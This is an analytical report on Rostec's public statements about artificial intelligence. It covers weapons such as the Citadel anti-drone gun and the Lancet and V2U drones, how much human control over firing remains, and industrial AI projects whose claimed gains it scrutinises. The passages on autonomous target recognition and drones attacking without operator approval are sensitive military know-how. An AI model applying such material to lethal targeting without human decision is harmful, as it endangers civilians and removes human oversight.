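# Rostec's public statements and official positions on artificial intelligence

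## What is Rostec, and who speaks for it on AI?

Rostec is a Russian state corporation that holds stakes in hundreds of manufacturers. They build fighter aircraft, helicopters, tanks and ammunition, as well as trucks, jet engines and hospital equipment. Since the late 2010s, many of these companies have announced work on artificial intelligence (AI), and Sergey Chemezov, who has run Rostec since it was founded, has also spoken about it. These statements are good evidence of what Rostec wanted people to hear, but much weaker evidence that a product works, and they often don't make clear which company made it.

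### Origins, size and the state defence order

President Vladimir Putin signed the law creating Rostec on 23 November 2007. A decree of July 2008 assigned it 426 entities. According to Rostec's *History of the company*, 148 of them were in decline or crisis, 28 were going through bankruptcy and 17 no longer did any business. More companies followed over the next decade, including Sozvezdie, which makes military communications equipment, in 2014, and the United Aircraft Corporation, which builds Sukhoi fighters, in 2018.

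Rostec is a state corporation, a legal entity that the Russian Federation sets up by a special law. It says its official functions include taking part in the state armament plan, selling high-tech goods at home and abroad, and advertising and exhibiting civil and military products.

Rostec had 727,000 employees in 2025 and revenue of more than 4.5 trillion roubles, according to the state news agency TASS in *Rostec's revenue up by 25% in 2025 to over $6.1 bln* (the headline figure should be $60.1 billion). Counts of its companies vary. Rostec's *Corporate culture* page gives about 800 manufacturers and research organisations. The Ukrainian group StateWatch, in *Empire of war* (2025), counts more than 1,000 enterprises, and Ukrainian intelligence has named 243 with links to military production. The counts probably differ partly because the sources disagree about what belongs to Rostec, which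 is also the main difficulty in attributing its statements.

Rostec's main military business is the state defence order, the government's yearly programme of weapons purchases. In 2012 the order brought in 196 billion of Rostec's 931 billion roubles of revenue, about a fifth. Rostec gives no comparable figure for the war years, but its civilian revenue allows an estimate of the military share. The table combines Rostec's figures with those from TASS for 2025. The shares after 2022 come from dividing one column by the other.

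| Year | Total revenue, roubles | Civilian revenue, roubles | Civilian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2.1 trillion | almost 1 trillion | 45% |
| 2023 | over 2.8 trillion | almost 1 trillion | about 35% |
| 2024 | over 3.61 trillion | 1.1 trillion | about 30% |
| 2025 | over 4.5 trillion | 1.12 trillion | about 25% |

Revenue more than doubled in three years, while civilian revenue barely changed. The non-civilian three quarters of 2025 revenue includes exports, so it somewhat overstates the state defence order, but nearly all the growth was military. In July 2026, however, Chemezov told Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin that net profit had fallen 42% in 2025, to 76.4 billion roubles, and that the corporation had little money of its own for investment projects, according to the Russian government's transcript, *Встреча Михаила Мишустина с генеральным директором государственной корпорации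 «Ростех» Сергеем Чемезовым*. www1.ru's *Rostec presented its development strategy until 2036* (2025), citing the business outlet RBC, reported that Rostec aims to earn half its revenue from civilian products. Its 2015 strategy also called for a shift toward civilian products. Rostec therefore has two audiences when it talks about AI, the military customer it depends on and the civilian market it has long planned to move into.

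Chemezov, born in 1952, is a former KGB officer who has known Putin since the 1980s, when both men were stationed in East Germany. According to the official biography in OCCRP's *Sergey Chemezov*, he headed the East German office of an industrial association called Luch from 1983 to 1988. He worked in the presidential administration from 1996 to 1999, then helped run the state arms-export companies until he took over Rostec in 2007. The Moscow Times' *Russia Is in a 'Fight for the Future' Against Western Innovation* (2025) describes him as a reputed close associate of the president. He speaks about AI as head of a state body, and Rostec's companies can hardly disown what he says.

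### Whose statement is it?

The reverse does not hold. A great deal of what appears under Rostec's name comes from much further down.

Rostec has a head office in Moscow with its own press service. The next level down consists of holdings, each a group of companies that design and build products in one industry. In October 2018 Rostec had 11 holdings in defence and four in civilian industries, and the head office directly managed more than 80 other organisations. *Strategic partners* lists more than 120 enterprises and research organisations in Roselektronika, the electronics holding, in an undated profile that uses the English name Rusel. Rostec companies have also bought shares in other firms. Still others are called "technology partners", which implies cooperation but doesn't specify whether Rostec owns any part of them.

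Rostec's press service tends to credit Rostec for the work of its holdings. In January 2024 it issued *Ростех внедрит искусственный интеллект на производстве авиадвигателей в Рыбинске*, whose headline means that Rostec will introduce AI in aircraft-engine production in Rybinsk. The text attributes the project to the United Engine Corporation, a Rostec holding, and the site is that holding's subsidiary ODK-Saturn. *Ростех приобрел 25% компании «Вансел»* (2025) announces Rostec's purchase of a quarter of OneCell, a firm that uses AI in cancer diagnosis, but the buyer was a holding called AIS. The trade press now does the same. ComNews' *ИИ-агенты "Ростеха" ускорили оценку стоимости строительства промышленных объектов с недель до дней* (2026) credits "Rostec's" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, with faster estimates of construction costs, though the agents belong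 to the holding RT-Engineering.

The text usually names the company in its first sentence, so none of this is dishonest. But someone who reads only the headlines would imagine a single AI programme run from Moscow, whereas the releases describe separate projects in separate companies. The sensible rule is to credit the lowest-level company the text names, and to treat a position as Rostec's own only when the head office or Chemezov states it.

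Kalashnikov, which makes small arms and drones, is a harder case because its ownership changed. Rostec's press releases list it among the well-known brands in the corporation's "portfolio", alongside the truck maker KAMAZ, but the 2018 list gives no shareholding. Rostec is commonly reported to have sold 49% of Kalashnikov to private investors in 2014 and to have agreed in 2017 to reduce its stake to 25% plus one share, which is enough to block major decisions but not to run the company.

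If that account is right, Rostec still held a majority stake in Kalashnikov in July 2017, when Kalashnikov announced a gun module with AI, but only a minority stake by the later Army forums, the Defence Ministry's arms exhibitions near Moscow. Its stake in the months around the sale is unclear because press reports of an agreement do not establish when the shares changed hands. Kalashnikov's AI claims are therefore best attributed to Kalashnikov, except where Rostec repeated them.

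In its press releases, Rostec calls the Russian face-recognition firm NtechLab a "partner", a term that could equally describe a supplier or a joint bidder. Press reports from 2018 are more specific, describing a minority stake held through a Rostec subsidiary. The OneCell release gives both the percentage and the buyer. Without those two facts about NtechLab for a given date, its products and opinions should be treated as its own rather than Rostec's.

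### Press releases, exhibitions and reports to the president

Most AI announcements reach the public as press releases, which are written to publicize a product or project. They are useful for establishing dates and company names, but their numbers come from the companies themselves. In November 2026, for instance, RT-Tekhpriemka, a Rostec company, announced that its TEXX.AI platform could now check design and production documents against industry standards six to seven times faster (ComNews, *"РТ-Техприемка" автоматизировала проверку конструкторской и технологической документации при помощи ИИ*, 2026). Verb tense also matters, because some releases describe plans. The Rybinsk release was about equipment that the plant *would* install and throughput that *would* double.

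Exhibition displays are meant to sell products. On Rostec's English home page in September 2026, five of the ten latest items announced exhibition displays, four of them at a single airshow in Egypt, and a sixth promoted the export of a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target). A visitor to a display can see the object but learns very little about the software inside.

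In interviews with state news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, often during exhibitions, managers can add details that the press service left out. The state owns both the agencies and Rostec, so interviewers have little reason to press for test results. In his signed columns, by contrast, Chemezov argues a case, usually about the economy or Russia's place in the world, and readers can take it as a position. His remark in June 2025 that Russia was in a "fight for the future" with its Western adversaries over new technology is a similar kind of statement, whatever the format.

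Chemezov also reports to the president or prime minister on the year's results and argues for money and support. State television shows part of the report, and the government publishes a transcript. The government's summary of the July 2026 meeting with Mishustin covers medicines, cars, electric buses, turbines and industrial robots, but not AI. That omission is probably better evidence of priorities than another press release would be, because time with the prime minister is scarce.

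### AI, automation and autonomy

Russian officials and companies use "AI", "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, and the differences matter for everything they claim.

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Engineers show it many images, each labelled as containing a vehicle or not, until it can sort new ones. Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed sequence of steps without a person, with or without AI. In the Rybinsk project, automated robotic stations feed turbine blades past cameras and mark them, while AI is used to detect defects in the camera images. If throughput does double, the robots could account for much of the increase.

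An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack, and much military AI doesn't do this. Vasily Elistratov, who oversees AI at the Defence Ministry, said at the Army-2024 forum that equipment returning from Ukraine for repair was getting remotely controlled gun modules and automatic target tracking, as Maxim Starchak reported in Defense News (2024). A person fires a remotely controlled gun. A tracker can keep the sights on a target that a person has chosen, and using a neural network for this doesn't make the weapon autonomous. Automation in weapons also long predates the current wave of AI. Starchak mentions Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for orchestrating a retaliatory nuclear strike.

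### The AI centres

Rostec has no publicly visible AI division. Its home page lists ten key industries, from aviation to new materials, and AI is not among them. But it has announced smaller AI units. The press service announced the best documented one on 10 October 2018, in *Ростех открыл Центр развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("Rostec has opened a centre for the development of artificial intelligence technologies").

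Sozvezdie, which belongs to Roselektronika, and Voronezh State University founded the centre. It is a unit of the university and spans its computer science, mathematics and applied mathematics faculties. Its first director was Ilya Vladimirov, who headed Sozvezdie's research and technology centre. Its fields were machine learning, big-data analysis and information processing. It opened with a curriculum and students, the strongest of whom were to start work at Rostec companies before graduating. Graduates were to go on to AI projects for civilian and military industry.

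This was a reasonable recruitment and training scheme. Alexey Bocharov, Sozvezdie's general director, said that few countries had their own AI technology and that Russian industry was among the leaders. The release contains no evidence for that, and a new master's-level programme is if anything a sign that the company was short of specialists.

Roselektronika set up its own laboratory in early 2022, according to Defense News, which calls it the Artificial Intelligence Technologies Research Laboratory and lists its topics as AI in radio communications, virtual reality, big data and deep neural networks (networks with many layers). Starchak's article gives no budget, staff numbers or results. No Rostec release about the laboratory is easy to find, so the evidence that it exists comes from one journalist. Pavel Luzin of the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, said the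 government was developing military AI through state-owned companies, including Rostec's. The article's explanation for placing such a unit in industry is that the Defence Ministry's own institutes have trouble with staffing, because the best graduates tend to go elsewhere.

### Does Rostec have an AI policy?

Rostec appears to have published no corporate AI strategy, AI principles or AI ethics commitment; searches in Russian and English turned up none. An internal document may exist, and the corporation's strategy to 2036 may deal with AI. The website www1.ru presented that strategy as the basis for reworking Rostec's business processes and structure.

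Rostec does publish policies on other matters. It approved a set of corporate values in 2021, and Transparency International Defence & Security (2021) used a 2017 policy signed by Chemezov, among other material, when it gave Rostec's anti-corruption measures 26 points out of 110. The nearest thing to a principle on AI is a line in the RT-Engineering announcement of September 2026 saying that people keep control and make the final decisions, but it covers only one holding's software for estimating building costs.

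Rostec is not on AI Alliance Russia's October 2025 list of signatories to Russia's voluntary code of AI ethics, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*. The list does include Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, as well as NtechLab, Istok (a microwave-electronics maker that belongs to Roselektronika) and a digital company of KAMAZ. However, it has only about 450 names, and Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* puts the number of signatories at more than 900 by 2025, so Rostec could be among the rest. Signing would not affect Rostec's main business, because AI Alliance Russia's *Code of Ethics* (2021) applies only to AI systems for civilian use.

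## What have Rostec and its companies claimed about AI in weapons?

Companies that are part of Rostec or linked to it have announced weapons with AI since at least 2017. The first to attract attention abroad was a gun turret, but little has been heard of it since. The most recent is Citadel, an anti-aircraft gun that Russian forces use. The announcements rarely make clear what the software does or whether a person still decides to fire.

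### The Kalashnikov module, 2017

Kalashnikov, in which Rostec probably still held a majority stake, announced a "fully automated combat module" on 5 July 2017. A combat module is a gun on a motorised mount with its own sensors. Sofiya Ivanova, the company's communications director, said that neural networks enabled the module to "identify targets and make decisions", according to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017), which didn't report what those decisions were.

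Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017) took this to mean a module that could identify its targets and shoot at them. Kalashnikov's sales pitch encouraged that reading. In a company video from the Army-2017 forum, republished by the American gun blog The Truth About Guns, deputy general director Vladimir Dmitriev said that the network "can make a decision on how to act" once it has recognised a potential target. The turret could work under remote control "or independently". This doesn't establish that the gun would fire without a command, because a turret that only follows a target by itself also works independently.

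Kalashnikov's head, Alexei Krivoruchko, told TASS just before the forum that the company couldn't show everything openly, but that "the technology is used successfully", according to Defense Mirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017). He expected serial production in 2018. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu tried the module at the forum on 22 August, but a minister trying out an exhibit is not much of a test, and TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017) gives no results.

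A year later Samuel Bendett, a researcher at the American organisation CNA, noted that there had been no further news of such modules until that week's Army-2018 forum. There is no readily available evidence that the promised production run took place, and the module is publicly known only as a prototype.

### Army-2018 and after

At Army-2018, Kalashnikov presented a more ambitious system, which linked several weapons and used a neural network to distribute orders among them, according to Bendett's *Russia Is Giving the World a Preview* (2018). Kalashnikov meant it to pass targets to Soratnik, an unmanned ground vehicle, and to several machine-gun modules. After "target confirmation", the coordinates would also go to assault boats and special forces. Bendett's account doesn't make clear whether a person or the system confirms the target, though the phrase suggests a person.

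Rostec itself used the same forum to announce Nerpa, an underwater vehicle for guarding coastal waters against small ships and saboteurs. Bendett mentions no AI in Nerpa, and an unmanned machine can be entirely remote-controlled. Several of the unmanned machines shown that week were still concepts.

The last Army forum appears to have been Army-2024, in August 2024. Rostec launched Citadel in May 2026 at an international security forum in the Moscow region.

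### Target recognition in the Lancet

The Lancet, a loitering munition from ZALA Aero, is a much stronger case because Russia has used it heavily in Ukraine. It first appeared publicly at Army-2019. ZALA is a drone maker linked to Kalashnikov, and Rostec is two steps removed from the Lancet, so the claims are ZALA's rather than Rostec's.

The fullest independent account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. ZALA says that AI has improved its drones' target recognition and resilience to electronic warfare, without naming the software or specifying the degree of autonomy. The reported upgrades to the Lancet include better cameras and neural networks retrained on larger datasets, which supposedly let it strike a particular weak point on a vehicle. ZALA has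 also said that Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones.

Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that the flight path in footage of a sea-drone strike looked like that of a drone under human control to the end. However, a Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. CSIS linked the name to IRRA, software that ZALA uses in civilian drones to detect fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure from live video. The link is plausible, but it is inferred from the similarity of the names.

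These accounts are compatible if the feature is optional. In the usual sequence CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station, which selects one and passes its coordinates and image to the Lancet. AI may help with finding the target and the last seconds of flight, but operators still approve the attack, so a Lancet used this way isn't an autonomous weapon.

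### Drone swarms

Chemezov reportedly discussed swarms of attack drones in an interview with the state news agency Sputnik on 27 January 2023. The original interview is hard to find, and without his wording it is unclear whether he was describing an existing product, a project under way or something he hoped for.

Kronshtadt, a private drone maker outside Rostec, had already made detailed claims about drone swarms. In 2021 it presented Grom, a large unmanned aircraft that it said would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop swarm software, which CSIS takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. At Army-2024 the company showed only a revised airframe.

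CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded swarms of this type, and members of the Ukrainian military couldn't confirm any use. Russia has been willing to try half-finished systems in combat, so CSIS concludes that these swarms probably never got beyond the concept stage. This argument is reasonable for Kronshtadt but weaker for Rostec, whose swarm work, if any, is even less publicly documented.

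### The plan for neural-network air defence

By 2026 Rostec's claims had shifted toward shooting drones down. In June the Serbian newspaper Politika reported that Rostec planned to build AI-based counter-drone systems (*„Rosteh” uvodi veštačku inteligenciju u rat protiv bespilotnih letelica*, 2026). It quoted Natalia Kotlyar, whom it called an expert of "the holding", which could mean Rostec or one of its companies. She said the strategic plan involved moving to advanced neural-network systems and constantly modernising existing ones. Politika gave the growing use of Starlink and autonomous AI on drones as the reason.

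The Russian original is hard to find, so this report relies on the Serbian wording, which describes a plan but names no product. Rostec had already unveiled Citadel the month before, and by October it was advertising Citadel's AI. Either Citadel was an early result of the plan, or Kotlyar had something more advanced in mind.

### How Citadel works

Citadel guards fixed sites, such as oil refineries and arms factories, against drones. It has two remotely controlled 30-millimetre guns, a radar, an optical station and a protected command post where two operators watch the sensor feeds, according to Lenta.ru's *Операторы зенитной «Цитадели» поработают в «деловой тишине»* (2026). Its shells burst at a programmed point and scatter fragments around the target. Argumenty i Fakty's *В Ростехе создают передвижную «Цитадель»* (2026) reported that a mobile version was still in development in November.

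On 24 November 2026 Chemezov told TASS that Citadel takes aim without a person. He said the radar detects the target, the system locks on and tracks it, and the person need "only press the button", according to Kommersant's *Чемезов: лазер «Ростеха» уничтожил тысячу дронов ВСУ за два месяца* (2026). Crews gave a fuller account to Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, in *Непреодолимый рубеж* (2026). The table combines the two accounts. Its column on AI is a judgement based on how such weapons generally work, because Rostec doesn't appear to have published a technical description of the software.

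| Step | What the machine does | Is AI necessary? | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Radar finds an object, and cameras show it | No, though a neural network could help tell a drone from a bird | The commander assigns the target, and an operator identifies it by eye |
| Tracking | The system locks on and follows the target | No, though image recognition could help with small drones | They step in if the system loses the target |
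| Aiming | A computer predicts the target's position, points the gun and sets where the shell will burst | No, this is mostly geometry and ballistics | Little or nothing |
| Firing | The gun fires | No | An operator presses the button |

Most of this is older than the current wave of AI. The Soviet Shilka, a four-barrelled anti-aircraft vehicle from the 1960s, had a radar that tracked aircraft and a computer that calculated how far ahead of them to aim. Citadel is presumably far better against small drones, but modern sensors and programmable shells could explain much of the improvement.

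Rostec's most specific claim about AI is that machine-learning algorithms let Citadel take account of a first miss and destroy the target with the second shot. It made the claim in October, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Ростех": Комплекс "Цитадель" сбивает крылатые ракеты и учится в бою* (2026). This could be real machine learning, or it could be ordinary feedback like that of the American Phalanx naval gun, which has been in service since 1980 and uses radar to track its outgoing rounds and correct its aim.

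Sources differ on whether to call the gun's fire control automated or AI-based. On 13 October Izvestia's *Неприступная «Цитадель»* (2026) described it as "automated". Three days later the Defence Ministry credited AI for the gun's low use of ammunition, according to Life.ru's *Умная пушка против дронов и катеров* (2026). Rostec soon called the fire control AI-based too. But in reports of Chemezov's November remarks, he praises the high degree of automation and doesn't mention AI.

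### Does Citadel work as well as Rostec says?

Citadel is in service. Crews have talked about using it, photographs from June show a gun at a firing position, and Putin saw the system in October in connection with the Centre-2026 exercise. This evidence does not establish how well it works.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that AI fire control lets Citadel hit 99% of its targets. A Serbian report of the same announcement, *Rusija predstavila svoj najnoviji PVO sistem Citadela* (2026), quotes Rostec as saying "up to" 99%, using "elements" of AI. That is a much weaker claim, since "up to" could refer to a single best result. Neither report gives the number or type of targets, or says who counted the hits.

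The crews' stories are more informative. One operator told Zvezda that a target had vanished from the commander's screen but stayed on an operator's. The commander assigned it again and the crew shot it down, then found that it had been two drones. So the system can lose a target or show two drones flying close together as one, and people sort out the problem. The crews also claimed to have shot down a Flamingo, a Ukrainian cruise missile, apparently with three rounds from a single press of the button. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported two rounds for a Flamingo. These may have been different missiles, but nobody has published a record that would show whether they were.

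Rostec officials have also given differing accounts of Citadel's sales. In September Bekkhan Ozdoev, Rostec's industrial director for weapons and ammunition, said that Citadel was in great demand. In November Chemezov complained that companies were in no hurry to buy it, according to Life.ru. Both could be true if the army wants the gun and refinery owners don't want to pay for it. In that case, Chemezov's praise for Citadel was partly a sales pitch to them.

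### The laser

In the November remarks to TASS, Chemezov also said that Rostec had installed a laser to protect one of its facilities in a border region, which he wouldn't name. He said it had shot down about a thousand drones in two months.

Outsiders can't check this without a location, a model name or a breakdown by type of drone. Russian state television had first shown a combat laser in operation on 30 August, but withheld its name, developer and power, according to *Russia shows for the first time the work of a Laser system* (2026). The laser may not have been Rostec's, since the head of a Russian drone centre had said the previous December that several companies working with the centre were developing anti-drone lasers, according to TASS's *Laser systems against drones to be used in Russia in 2026* (2025).

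A laser of this kind is plausible. The beam stays on one spot until it burns through, and the drone catches fire or breaks up. In Vesti's *Эксперт Кнутов заявил, что в приграничье появился сжигающий тысячи дронов лазер* (2026), the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov put the cost at a little over 200 roubles a pulse, but said that bad weather weakens the beam and that lasers only supplement other air defences. Keeping a beam on a moving drone requires precise automatic tracking, which may or may not use AI. The published remarks don't include any claim that it does, so the statement about a thousand drones shouldn't count as a claim about AI.

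### What has Rostec said about human control?

Rostec doesn't seem to have said publicly that a person must approve each shot from its weapons. When its managers mention the operator, they usually say how little the operator has to do.

Ozdoev made the strongest claim. He called Citadel and TKB-1167, a system with four machine guns, "robots" that are automated at every stage from detecting a target to destroying it, in RIA Novosti's *В "Ростехе" рассказали о новых зенитных комплексах ТКБ-1167 и "Цитадель"* (2026). Taken literally, this means that no person presses the button Chemezov described. The crews' accounts contradict that, as does Alexei Pankratov, the commander of a counter-drone regiment, who said that the soldier only decides whether to shoot, as Vesti reported. Ozdoev was probably exaggerating, though Citadel may have a fully automatic mode that the crews didn't mention.

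Rostec has also said that Citadel can work "autonomously". In context, this means that it can operate by itself or as part of a larger air-defence network, as RIA Novosti reported. The word does not refer to who decides to fire.

Pressing a button can be a real decision or a formality. One operator told Zvezda that destroying a target takes about 15 seconds, depending on the range, and that he and his colleagues first look at what it is. That is enough time to recognise a drone, but probably not to question what the system shows. The stakes are lower than with a gun aimed at people, provided that no civilian aircraft is nearby. The crews describe the human role in current practice, but Rostec has not committed to keeping it. The clearest statement from a Rostec company that people make the final decision is still the one about software for estimating building costs.

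### What outside researchers have found

CSIS found that the most useful military AI is narrow and cheap, and that companies with both civilian and military customers have integrated it better than Russia's traditional arms industry. Volunteers working in garages developed the Molniya drone, for example, and the state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective. After an operator locks onto a target, onboard software follows a moving, high-contrast object and steers the drone even if jamming cuts the link, but it can't tell a tank from a tractor. Still, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which cost far more.

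In August 2025, Kalashnikov agreed with Project Archangel, a volunteer drone network, to evaluate independent developers' designs and select some for mass production.

CSIS also believes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, a drone called V2U. Its account of V2U doesn't mention any Rostec company. V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contacting an operator. They used an Nvidia computer and, reportedly, an image-recognition network called YOLOv5 to find targets. If that analysis is right, nobody could have approved their targets after launch.

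CSIS cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This is weaker evidence because V2Us from June and July still had mobile-network modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

CSIS used open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. This approach works well for drones that come down in Ukraine, where specialists can take them apart, but is much less useful for a gun or laser guarding a site inside Russia. The study also appears to predate Citadel's debut. Rostec's newest claims are therefore among the hardest for outsiders to check.

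## What has Rostec said about AI in industry and the economy?

In a column for RBC on 24 June 2025, Chemezov argued that Russia should build new industries on AI and other new technologies, and that the state should help pay for them. The AI projects that Rostec's companies have announced are much more modest. Most inspect parts, draft documents or watch for rule-breaking, and the companies' own figures are usually the only evidence that they help.

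### Chemezov's case for cheap money

The column's argument runs roughly as follows, in the English accounts by The Moscow Times, by Litnarovych, in *Putin’s Defense Chief Warns Russia Faces “Storm With No End in Sight”*, and by Artemchuk, in *Russia short on funds for technological leap forward*:

1. Other powers will decide Russia's future unless it replaces imports and can make critical technology itself.
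2. Russia shouldn't try to catch up with Western technologies that took decades and trillions of dollars to develop, because catching up would give it no competitive advantage.
3. It should invest instead in technologies that create new industries and displace old ones, such as AI and quantum technology.
4. High interest rates prevent Rostec's companies from investing in research, modernisation and production.
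5. The government therefore has to provide cheap long-term money.

The advice not to catch up partly conflicts with the call to replace imports, which usually means making a Russian version of something that already exists, as Rostec is doing with the SJ-100 airliner. A country can do this and also invest in new industries, but the two compete for the same engineers and money.

AI is also an odd choice for a country that wants to avoid having to catch up, because American and Chinese companies already lead the field and have spent enormous sums on it. Kiselev's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment is titled *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*. Chemezov could answer that a factory can benefit from AI even if the best models are foreign. That is true, but AI would then mostly improve existing industries, which is a smaller ambition than the column's.

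His point about the cost of borrowing is better supported. The Bank of Russia had cut its key rate to 20% on 6 June, but its governor promised to keep monetary conditions tight "for a long time" (Nabiullina, 2025, *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina*). In the week of the column, Chemezov said that manufacturing profitability had averaged about 6.3% over 11 years, while loans had cost 10.6% (www1.ru, 2025).

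Those figures are weaker support than they look. If manufacturers earned less than the cost of a loan over 11 years, the record rates that the central bank introduced in October 2024 can't be the whole problem. If the 6.3% is profit as a share of sales, it isn't comparable with an interest rate, because a company whose yearly sales are twice its capital would earn 12.6% on that capital. As an example of the damage, Chemezov said that Rostec had frozen three of its five planned plants for generating power from household waste, which are not AI projects.

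It doesn't follow that the state should lend cheaply. At that month's St Petersburg economic forum, the economy minister said Russia was on the verge of recession, while Nabiullina argued that it no longer had the resources that had driven its earlier growth, according to the Polish think tank OSW (2025). If Nabiullina was right, and workers and machines were already scarce, cheap loans would mainly help Rostec outbid other companies for them, which would raise prices. Chemezov's best reply is that new technology lets the same workers produce more, but for AI that depends on whether Rostec's projects work.

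A year later, borrowing was still expensive. Herman Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sber, said the economy "cannot survive long" at the current key rate, according to Meduza's *Sberbank chief Gref says Russian economy ‘cannot survive long’* (2026).

### What Rostec's companies say AI does for them

The table shows the stage each project had reached when Rostec or the company described it. No independent measurement of any project's benefits appears to be public, though a regulator has at least reviewed OneCell's software.

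| Project | Date | Stage | Claimed result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbine-blade inspection, ODK-Saturn | January 2024 | Plan | Throughput to double |
| Monitoring of rubbish bins, NtechLab | May 2024 | Trials finished in five cities, under way in three | No figure |
| Predicting equipment failures, RT-Tekhpriemka | December 2024 | Trial | At least 99% accuracy |
| Cancer diagnosis, OneCell | February 2025 | In use | Over a million diagnoses |
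| Aircraft design, United Aircraft Corporation | May 2026 | Pilot | Some structures designed 11 times faster |
| Coding agents, RT-Tekhpriemka | August 2026 | In use | Teams of 10–12 cut to 3–4 |
| Technical documents, Irkutsk aircraft plant | September 2026 | In use | No figure |
| Checks on protective gear, Yakovlev | December 2026 | Trial finished, full launch due soon | No figure |

### Inspecting blades and predicting breakdowns

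Rostec predicted that the Rybinsk project would double the throughput of blade inspection. Evgeny Alekseev, ODK-Saturn's director of digital transformation, was slightly more cautious in the press release, saying that defect detection would be almost twice as fast and that throughput would grow "noticeably". Faster detection won't double throughput if blades then have to wait for a person to judge the doubtful cases.

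It is unclear whether the robotic stations ever went into operation. Rostec separately said the plant had introduced neural networks into another kind of inspection, in which a dye seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. *A technique for automated analysis of the blade surface for defects* (Alekseev, Lomanov and Ivanov, 2025), published in a university journal, describes a method of this kind. But two of the three authors work at ODK-Saturn, and the lead author appears to be the manager who promoted the 2024 project, so the article isn't independent evidence.

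The idea is sound. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026), an article on GE Aerospace's own site, reports that the American engine maker sent out its first AI-guided robots for inspecting turbines in autumn 2024. ODK-Saturn was therefore doing useful work on a problem that a Western competitor was also solving, rather than creating a new industry.

RT-Tekhpriemka's system for predicting equipment failures collects data from sensors on moving parts and uses software with "elements" of AI to estimate how long the machine will last. In December 2024, Rostec said the system had no analogues and could predict remaining service life with at least 99% accuracy. The system was still in trials at Rostec plants. Checking such forecasts properly means waiting for machines to wear out, and Rostec didn't say how many machines had done so.

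Russian technology advertising uses the phrase "no analogues" so often that Russians mock it by running the words together, as *analogovnet*. The claim is also hard to believe here, since industrial companies around the world sell software that predicts breakdowns. It is best ignored unless the company names the rival products and says how it compared them.

### Coding and paperwork

RT-Tekhpriemka's coding agents help its staff write specifications, produce and analyse code, and support users. They run on the company's own servers, so its data stays in-house. ComNews reported the claim that three or four people now do projects that used to need 10 to 12 developers, a cut of 60% to 75%.

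The company's other figures don't support that claim. It said that labour on individual tasks had fallen by 15–20%, which would reduce a team of 10 to about eight, and that some operations had become up to 80% faster. Even if every operation were 80% faster, the work of 10 people would still need between five and six. Perhaps the smaller teams take longer, or the company is comparing its easiest recent projects with harder old ones. Coding agents can save a great deal of labour, so the claim could be true, but the company would have to publish the hours spent on matched projects to support it.

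Andrei Soinov, who runs the Irkutsk plant that builds the MC-21 airliner, gave a more believable account. He said the plant was actively using AI, "as far as I know", but so far mostly for routine work such as preparing technical documentation, according to the business news agency Prime (2026, *ИИ активно применяется на Иркутском авиазаводе*).

### GigaChat and aircraft design

The United Aircraft Corporation, a Rostec company, is testing GigaChat, Sber's language model. The corporation's head, Vadim Badekha, announced the pilot project's results at a technology conference in May 2026. GigaChat works with T-FLEX, a Russian engineering design platform, on routine parts such as wing ribs and their fasteners, and engineers get design options in minutes instead of hours, according to www1.ru's *OAK accelerated aircraft development 11-fold with Sberbank's AI* (2026). GigaChat presumably gives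 instructions to conventional design software, since a language model produces text, but Badekha doesn't explain this in his published remarks.

The headline greatly overstates the result, because Badekha's figure applied to designing typical structures, not to developing an aircraft. If designing such structures took a tenth of the total development time, doing it 11 times faster would shorten development by about 9%.

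By October, one headline for Udinmwen's (2026) *Russian aerospace maker turns to local AI for aircraft design* suggested that Moscow could use GigaChat to design a rival to the American F-22 fighter. But Şencan (2026) points out in *Rusya Savaş Uçakları Tasarımında Yapay Zekâ Kullanmaya Hazırlanıyor* that the corporation hasn't said the pilot project is for a new fighter. Şencan also reports that when the corporation said calculations for cabin heat and hydraulic networks now take days instead of months, it credited digital design methods in general, not GigaChat.

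Much of this work is catching up. Dassault Systèmes, Siemens and Autodesk withdrew their design software from Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United Aircraft Corporation has since moved about 4,000 engineering workstations to Russian programs. Airbus (2026) has also turned to a domestic AI company. It signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI on 28 May, the same month as Badekha's announcement, to use AI in everything from initial design to onboard systems.

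Faster design also wouldn't fix the corporation's most visible problem, the delay to its new airliner. In June 2026 Putin said that the MC-21 was about two years late, partly because of trouble with its wing. The aircraft has already been designed, but it hasn't yet been certified with Russian parts. Officials now expect certification at the end of 2027.

### OneCell and cancer diagnosis

OneCell is the strongest case, because other organisations have examined its product. Its software analyses microscope images of tissue samples from cancer patients. When Rostec announced its 25% stake in OneCell in February 2025, it said the software had gone through clinical studies in Moscow and St Petersburg and tests at a state institute for medical equipment. Roszdravnadzor, the Russian health regulator, had registered it. Registration is evidence that the software met Russia's requirements for a medical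 product, but not of how often it is right, and Rostec's announcement gave no test results.

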